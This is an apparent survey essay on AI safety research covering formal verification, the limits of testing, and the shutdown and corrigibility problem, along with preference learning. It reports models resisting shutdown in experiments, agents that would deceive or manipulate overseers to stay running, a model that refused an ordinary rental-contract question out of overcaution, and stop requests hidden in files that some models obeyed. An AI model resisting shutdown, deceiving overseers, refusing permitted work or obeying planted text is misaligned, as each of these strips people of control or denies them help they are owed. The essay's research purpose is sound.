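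Yao raises a different objection to choosing a safe design, arguing that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. But a set of measure zero is only hard to hit at random. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly one half, yet anyone can write down one half. The objection is stronger against training, which searches among possible networks without anyone specifying the result. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that they would need such a list to produce the examples that would make a learned system safe. This assumes that safety is as complicated as the task. Sometimes it is, but a rule such as "never send data outside this computer" can be simple even when the agent's work is complicated.

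Engineers can therefore make a proof easier by choosing which property to prove, as well as which system to prove it about. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers. One proves that aligning a system with all human values is intractable. The other finds that corrigibility belongs to a narrow class of aims to which this result does not apply.

A safety proof covers only the system as it was when the proof was made. If the system later rewrites itself, the proof may no longer apply, and by Rice's theorem no general method can determine which changes are safe. Designers could allow only changes that come with their own proof, but this would block some harmless improvements, and it would work only if the system could not bypass the rule.

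### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proving that a program sorts a list only requires facts about the program. Proving that an AI system will not hurt anyone also requires facts about the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who include Bengio, set out a family of methods that combine three components:

| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
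| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's actions | A simulator learned from data that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A rule in plain language that another AI interprets | A comprehensive definition of safety in formal logic |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

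For a self-driving car, the specification might be a rulebook on traffic law and collisions. The world model would cover the car's sensors, the weather and how other road users behave. While the car was driving, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still held, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they did not.

A proof that an AI system is safe applies to the real world only as far as the world model used in the proof is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe over n steps in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% over a thousand steps, but only 37% over a million. Even a very good model may therefore not be enough to guarantee the safety of a system that acts continuously.

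Some formally verified systems have already failed because their models differed from reality. Dalrymple and colleagues mention systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical behaviour of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. In a hypothetical case from Großmann, an AI helps a company improve how a drug binds to a protein, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No world model could have included the pathogen before it existed, although a cautious one could have allowed for the possibility.

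Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build world models, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But a system could understand enough to cause a disaster long before anyone understood enough to rule one out, because it needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a proof of safety has to cover them all.

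The largest programme in this field, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched it in 2024 to show that leading AI models could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it dropped its plan to train specialised models because ordinary commercial models were acquiring the necessary skills faster than he had expected. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, ARIA moved £18 million from that plan into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

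The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Such a firewall is useful, but it protects people from only some of the things an AI might do and does not guarantee that the AI is safe. World models for open-ended environments are at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn from experience while building a model they can analyse formally. It cites promising results for separate parts of this idea, but combining them is still a plan.

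### Checking proofs and stating what to prove

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proof was very laborious even for fairly simple software, and hoped that AI would make it easier. AI has since become much better at mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, that ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had to read all 17 million lines, because a small, trusted program can check a proof of any length. Dalrymple and colleagues estimated that such a program would be a few hundred lines long.

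Checking proofs is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, and increasingly so is finding them. Ammann also expects AI to find certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that show a controller will keep a machine stable. A certificate can be very hard to find but is much easier to check, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it.

AI safety lacks an exact, agreed statement of what to prove, which mathematicians have for the Riemann hypothesis. A proof establishes only the statement proved. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the original items. This is a form of reward hacking, and a proof checker would approve it. ARIA expects proof checkers to be harder to cheat than ordinary tests because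 a proof must cover every case, but a mistake in the specification also applies to every case.

Ammann accordingly expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. This looks manageable for software with a clear purpose. For a general assistant, however, someone would have to define "harmful advice" for every user and situation, and whether advice is harmful may depend on facts about the user's life.

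### What tests can show

Developers of today's leading models rely mainly on tests. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
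|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A model that never attacks anyone in 100 independent scenarios could still attack in nearly 3% of similar ones. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car that drives a million miles without needing intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is probably true, but the drive is only modest evidence for it, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing.

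These figures also hold only if real use resembles the tests. Other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Users who want a model to misbehave choose their requests deliberately. If one prompt in a million defeats the safeguards, an attacker can search for that prompt and publish it, making the failure common. Someone could also build in a secret trigger that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. Models that can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may also behave differently in real use.

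For these reasons, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research needs different standards from the rest of AI. One success is informative when a researcher wants to show that a system can do something, but a safety researcher has to show that nobody can make the system do certain things. If a model scores 99.9% on a safety benchmark, the failures in the remaining 0.1% are more informative than the score. The paper recommends treating safety claims as conjectures and trying hard to refute them.

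Testers can need fewer trials than the table lists if they understand how a system works. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade, without tests on millions of bridges. Combining safeguards also reduces the number of trials needed. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same action only once in a million. Confirming each monitor's rate takes about 3,000 clean trials, while confirming the combined rate directly would take about 3 million. However, if the monitors are language models trained on similar text, they may well overlook the same things, and their failures would not be independent.

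### When a small failure rate is good enough

Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, because even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. A single failure can also spread if an AI copies itself or influences other systems. Competition may also favour systems that perform better at the expense of alignment, which could raise an initially low failure rate over time.

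Whether a low failure rate is enough depends on what each failure does. A thousand bad translations a day among a billion would be an excellent record, but the same rate of attempts to break into hospitals would be an emergency. A low failure rate is enough when each failure does limited harm, people can notice and repair it, and one failure does not make others more likely. Most present uses of AI, such as drafting letters or suggesting code that a programmer will review, roughly meet these conditions.

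Engineers in other industries already relate the acceptable frequency of an accident to its severity. Yao uses a standard formula for this,

F × N^α ≤ k,

where F is how often accidents that kill N people may happen, k is a constant, and α is at least 1. Suppose α is 1 and a society tolerates one accident a day that kills a single person. By the same standard, it could tolerate an accident that kills 8 billion people about once in 22 million years. No programme of testing could demonstrate such a rate directly. Yao concludes that the acceptable error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable, but this assumes that more capable systems can always do more damage. The damage also depends on what people allow a system to control.

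Developers can't yet prove much about a large language model, but they can test it, and they may be able to prove safety properties of the equipment around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Each proof would need only a short specification and a limited model of the world. If these barriers hold, an AI failure does less harm, so a failure rate high enough to measure in tests may be acceptable. The approach becomes less reliable as systems grow more capable, because a superintelligence might find a way around the barriers that the proofs did not cover, such as persuading someone to give it access.

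## What must be known to build a system that accepts correction?

An off switch or any other barrier protects people only if the system does not get around it. Most programs do not pose this problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them. A capable agent with internet access might know about its off switch and be able to disable it, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of using it. Whether it shut down would then depend on its goals as well as on what people wanted.

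An agent with a goal doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even a robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Telling the agent that its goal is a mistake wouldn't help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent judges any proposed change of goal by the goal it already has, and by that standard the change usually looks bad.

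### Why a reward for shutting down is not enough

The simplest remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down once someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues wanted such an agent to shut down when people press the button, not to prevent them from pressing it or cause them to press it, to build only helpers and successors that also obey the button, and otherwise to do its task well.

A fixed reward easily breaks the second or third requirement. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100 points and there is a 30% chance that people will press the button. For 5 points' worth of effort, the agent can make sure that they don't press it, or that they do. Its average score is then:

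| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Stop people from pressing it | Get people to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82 | 95 | 35 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 150 | 115 | 95 | 145 |

With a reward of 40 for being shut down, the agent does best by deceiving people so that it can keep running, and with a reward of 150 it does best by alarming them into shutting it down. Any reward between about 83 and 107 gives it no reason to do either. But if manipulation lowered the agent's score by only 0.1 points, the reward would have to be between 99.7 and 100.1. The better an agent is at manipulating people, the more exactly its designers must set the reward, and the right value keeps changing as the agent's prospects improve or worsen.

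Stuart Armstrong proposed automatically adjusting the agent's reward so that it always equals what the agent would expect to receive if nobody pressed the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this "utility indifference" shuts down on command and will not give up any reward to change the chance of a press. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two new problems.

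One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. If it were writing software for construction machines, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make them obey the stop signal. The other problem is that the agent gains from pressing its own button after bad luck. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if tails, for an average of 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent earns 10. The adjusted reward for shutting down is then also 10, so the arm doubles the agent's expected score. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead do damage after bad luck, to make people press it.

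Penalizing deception doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would still gain from misleading people and would search for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. Even "shut down" is hard to define, because an agent halfway through a building project might endanger people by stopping all its machines at once.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's final goal. Such an agent, if it escaped human control and reached its off button, would press the button and do no further harm. They accept that an agent without access to the button might manipulate people into pressing it, but they consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

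### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent a reason to value people's judgement. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

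Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to a human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. If it acts alone, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it defers to a human who always decides correctly, the human permits the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Deferring is better by 2 points because the human can tell whether the action is good and the robot can't.

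Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, whichever kind of action it is. The human then permits the good action with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, so deferring is worth

9(1 − p) − 2p = 9 − 11p.

This is more than 7 only if p is below 2/11, or about 18%. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more certain:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
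|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for robots whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C.

Δ is the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative. S measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its value rises, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² approaches zero, the first term disappears and only the loss from being overruled remains.

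Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Making a robot as uncertain as possible is also a poor way to guarantee deference, because the robot could not then tell which actions are worth proposing. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions available to the robot.

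Others have extended the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. But a robot that is very certain and considers the human irrational still has less reason to defer.

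### Assistance games and fully updated deference

Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, wants to build AI in general on this principle. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he describes assistance games, in which machines act in people's interests while treating those interests as partly unknown. He expects such machines to defer to people, to leave alone any part of the world that people may not want changed, and to accept being switched off. Researchers have built a version that helps a Minecraft player by working out what the player is trying to make, but Russell says the method is still some way from replacing products such as ChatGPT. Researchers don't yet know how to model how real people are irrational, how to serve many people at once, or how to stop a machine from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

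A deeper objection is that the off-switch game also assumes the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. In the example above, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9. If the robot had another way to learn what the human wants that erred only 1% of the time, relying on it would be worth about 8.9.

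If the robot's method is that good, ignoring the switch serves the human better. The danger is that the method is wrong and the robot cannot recognise this. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would be uncertain what satisfies people, so it would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being switched off, because it could then no longer give people the drugs. People can correct its beliefs about what satisfies them, but not its goal of maximising satisfaction.

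This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything that its rule treats as evidence about people's values, a protest gives it no new information and therefore no reason to stop. Designers could make the machine uncertain about the rule too, but that only helps if the correct rule is among the possibilities it considers and people's behaviour can reveal which one is correct. The second condition is hard to meet because people's choices are a poor guide to their values. Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a good reason to defer while it is still learning, but people may need the off switch most when it has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion.

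### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley looked for a solution that wouldn't require the machine to understand human values. He first proved three theorems about when agents interfere with a shutdown button. Each theorem depends on conditions that seem harmless, such as consistent preferences.

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause a press. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.
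2. An agent with enough preferences to be useful will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them.
3. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. Patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

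An agent can be relied on to leave its shutdown button alone only if it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley chose to drop completeness, the condition that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If you are exactly indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes you prefer it. Someone with incomplete preferences might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

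Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The agent would choose at random between a short life and a long one, however much better one of them was. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent would act in an uncertain world as though it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It would therefore not use resources to prevent a shutdown, even if its only goal was to make paperclips.

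He calls this a third line of defence, for use if developers fail to make a system fully aligned or reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human judgements. For instance, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. Choosing at random between different lengths is much simpler to learn.

An agent with incomplete preferences may not keep them. It can accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, and it might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that the agent could also avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but developers would have to train it to do so.

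Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the training method with Thornley. Their agents collected coins in small grids and could delay shutdown by stepping on a certain square. Each agent played the same grid repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. The reward for a coin was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of that length, i is the number of the round, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the short life twice gets 90% of the usual reward for choosing it a third time, but 111% for choosing the long one. Because it can't remember what it chose before, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

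The agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for both neutrality between lengths and usefulness in grids they had not seen in training. A language model choosing between written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1 for usefulness. The method therefore generalises to new cases of the same kind, but none of these systems could have resisted a real shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the usefulness score also misses a loss in performance. The score compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the length it chose. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long one a coin worth 1,000, an ordinary agent collects 1,000. A perfectly neutral agent averages 501 and still gets the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The loss may be smaller in practice, since few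 tasks offer an agent such a direct choice of how long to run, but nobody has measured it on realistic work.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes what he calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. He gives the agent five separate objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. defer to people;
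2. preserve their access to the off switch;
3. be truthful;
4. have little impact on the world beyond the task;
5. do the task, for a reward that has an upper limit.

The limit on the task reward matters because a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty for disobedience. If the agent can gain at most 1 point from the task and loses 10 for disobeying, no success at the task makes up for disobeying. Nayebi proves that his agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game in which neither side sees everything, and he also gives guarantees for longer interactions.

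The guarantees hold only if the five objectives measure what their names suggest and the agent pursues them. A language model trained to score well on truthfulness, for example, may learn only to sound truthful. The agent may also accept small risks of disobeying. With the weights in this example, a 5% chance of disobeying lowers its expected score by only half a point, so it would take that risk for a full point of task reward. Designers could give obedience absolute priority, but then the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce even a tiny chance of disobeying. They would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and set the weights accordingly.

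### What current models do when people tell them to stop

Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard as these theorems suggest. His dog likes to eat unpleasant things it finds on walks but drops them when asked, because his request changes what it wants. Similarly, an AI would learn from an urgent request to shut down that people see a danger, and if it cared at all about their wishes, it would have a reason to comply. An agent that often fails to do what people want may still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

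This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable. But Thorstad's alternative depends on the AI caring about human wishes, so developers would still have to know how to train an AI to care about them and how to check that it does.

In the best-known experiment on shutdown resistance, Jeremy Schlatter and others had 13 models solve a series of mathematics problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply, so much of the original behaviour was probably confusion about which instruction mattered more.

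*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and broader evidence. It inserted stop requests into records of half-finished programming work and let seven models continue. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that their operator had sent the request. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two standard sets of tasks, and in 1.4% of cases taken from real developers' sessions. The highest rate on any set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The models often gave finishing the job as their reason, and few of their stated reasons suggest a wish to survive.

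A system that accepts correction must also be able to tell who has the authority to correct it, because one that stops whenever any text tells it to is easy to sabotage. In a separate test without signatures, the study's researchers hid stop requests in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 hidden ones. Qwen ignored all 32, but without signatures it had also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on the same set of tasks.

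### From safe situations to dangerous ones

None of these tests gave a model a real opportunity to escape human control. Nobody can safely run that test, because a model that failed it would already have escaped. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental one in controlling an AI's motives. He divides the work into four steps:

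1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions in safe situations, where it could not successfully go rogue, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking, meaning behaving well in order to mislead people about how it would behave elsewhere.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises between safe situations until there is good reason to be confident that it will also follow instructions in the dangerous ones it will meet.
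4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those dangerous situations.

Carlsmith thinks the last step may be fairly easy but the first three require significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI systems will speed up. The order matters because researchers can learn how an AI would behave in dangerous situations by testing it in harmless ones that differ in similar ways, provided it isn't trying to hide how it would behave elsewhere. If it is, more of these tests may only give them false confidence.

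Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives AI systems strange drives, which would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith replies that strange drives are fatal mainly in a system that pushes the whole world towards some long-term outcome. He argues that a system that follows instructions has to meet a less demanding requirement, which is to reliably refuse certain actions. He compares such a system to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use.

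The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agent with long-term goals might look for a way to gain power that its refusals don't cover, whereas a classifier doesn't look for images that will fool it. Carlsmith acknowledges this and agrees that relying on such refusals in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He is more hopeful about intermediate systems that could help with further safety research.

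### Whether good behaviour scales

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this when they worked together at OpenAI around 2018. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well when made larger. Irving expects a sudden shift as models pass human level, because people will no longer understand the work they are rewarding. Like Hubinger, he puts little weight on evidence from models that people can still supervise.

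Irving's distrust comes partly from Sparrow, the chatbot that wrote racist poems. He answers the objection that Sparrow was a weak model with a recent example. Claude Fable refused to help with a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack. That error was harmless and overcautious, so it shows that generalisation is still imperfect but not that it becomes dangerous.

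Training constrains a model's behaviour in new situations more than one formal argument for pessimism assumes. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, which leaves its behaviour in new situations almost unconstrained. They concluded that it would probably avoid shutdown when there are many other options. Thorstad objects that real models learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. But an albino snake is only a small step from the training examples, and Irving is worried about a much larger step.

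Another optimistic argument is that developers train models on tasks lasting at most a few weeks, so the models won't learn to carry out a takeover that would need years. Irving disagrees because a model that can write a plan in a week, and complete each part in a week, may be able to carry out a plan lasting years.

### Personas

Developers train a language model to keep to a particular character, called its persona. If the model's behaviour depends on its persona, they might make it corrigible by giving it a persona that accepts correction. They wouldn't have to foresee every situation, because the model would do what that character would do.

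Irving says the leading companies go about this differently. Anthropic mostly explains general virtues to its models and adds a few firm rules. OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people than on the model's own sense of right and wrong. Nobody knows which approach would work better for a superintelligence.

In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave worse in many unrelated ways, which is some evidence that character matters. Good character might spread in the same way. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that learns from human writing may pick up human drives. Russell's example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. A wish not to die would be another such drive, and it is very common in human writing.

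It is also unclear how stable a persona is. Irving wants researchers to find out how personas change during training and from one run of a model to the next. He doesn't know how to tell a malicious model from one playing a malicious part, and says a takeover would be equally bad either way. Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack while continuing to carry it out, so the persona developers see in conversation may not govern what a model does in a long task.

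The companies also hope that well-behaved models will help supervise the training of their successors. Irving remarks that this would probably work if a perfect superintelligence could supervise all the weaker models that came before it. Developers instead have to use weaker, imperfect models to supervise stronger ones, and they don't know whether the flaws will shrink or grow with each generation.

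### The missing knowledge

Researchers already know several ways to give an idealised agent a reason to accept shutdown. They would need to know five more things before relying on such a disposition in a system more capable than its supervisors:

- **What counts as correction.** Developers need a usable definition of manipulation, of a safe way to stop an unfinished job, and of who may give the order when people disagree.
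- **What obedience costs.** Nobody has shown that an agent can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in realistic work, including the one about successors, and still be useful enough that companies would choose it.
- **What training has produced.** Researchers need a method that can tell a model that accepts correction from one that only acts that way while it is being tested. They could try the method on models in which another team had deliberately hidden a tendency to resist.
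- **How the disposition carries over.** A theory of generalisation should predict, from situations where a model cannot resist, how often it will resist where it can. Researchers could check such predictions on each new generation of models in safe situations. Irving proposes adding small experiments and mathematical models that imitate the shift past human level, since the data from present systems all come from below it.
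- **Whether it lasts.** The disposition has to survive further training, long tasks, attempts by outsiders to remove it, and the system's own work on its successors. Tests on a finished model cannot establish this, because each of these can change the model or replace it.

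## What must be known about what people want?

People can correct only the mistakes they notice, and some mistakes can't be undone. Even an AI that accepts correction therefore needs a good idea of what people want before it acts. The obvious way to learn this is to watch what people do, which is largely how assistance games work. But people often fail to do what is best by their own standards, so an AI that learns from their behaviour also has to know how they go wrong.

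### Why behaviour does not reveal values

AI researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random errors. In the standard model, Boltzmann rationality, the chance that someone chooses an option is proportional to

exp(b × V),

where V is the option's value to that person and b measures how reliably they choose well. With b at zero they choose at random, and with a very large b they almost always take the best option.

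Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. In this model the logarithm of the odds equals b times the difference in value between A and B, so that product must be 1. Very different people fit:

| Assumed b | What kind of chooser this is | Value of A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fairly reliable | 1 more |
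| 0.5 | Careless | 2 more |
| −1 | Tends to pick the worse option | 1 less |

Watching the same choice a million times would measure the 73% more exactly but wouldn't separate these cases. Watching other choices helps a little. If the person also picks B over C 88% of the time, the logarithm of those odds is about 2, compared with about 1 for the 73%, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, whatever b is. But if b is negative, the whole ranking is reversed.

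If b, which measures how reliably a person chooses what they value more, is the same for every choice, confusing a b of 1 with a b of 0.5 does no harm, because doubling all of someone's values doesn't change which option is best for them. But b varies. People may choose a job after weeks of thought and a lunch in seconds, and a machine that assumes one b for both will misjudge how they would trade pay against health. A negative b means that someone tends to choose what they value less, which fairly well describes a smoker who is trying to quit but lights up 73% of the time. A machine that assumed b = 1 would conclude that the smoker wants cigarettes and might order more.

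*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the problem is general. It divides a person into a reward function, which represents their values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all their biases. A machine can observe only the resulting behaviour. Even with a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit, because the planner could be one that produces this behaviour whatever the person values. Whatever the machine then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

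Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations come out about as short as any explanation can be, because a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into each of them:

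- The person values nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action they hate most.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to record the size of every bias in every situation. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite values and always plans against them. Both produce the same behaviour, and the second program is barely longer. (Program length depends on the programming language,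 so the result assumes one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.)

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to value or how they tend to err, and that it can't get these from observing behaviour alone. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. But the paper's theorem does not show that good assumptions are hard to find. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions. Researchers have not stated these precisely enough for a machine to use.

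*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a candidate from psychology called resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A machine that made this assumption could recognise a goal behind a failed plan, and would give more weight to choices people made after long thought. It would also reject the explanation that a person always does what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as adaptations to an ancestral environment assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not. Resource rationality is a normative assumption, so it doesn't refute the theorem, but psychologists can at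 least test its predictions about when people make mistakes.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a perfect list of someone's preferences would be enough. A preference ranks two options without giving the reason, and the reason determines what the person would want in a new situation. Two people could both turn down a night job at a casino, one because of the hours and the other because they think gambling is wrong. Only the first might accept a day job there.

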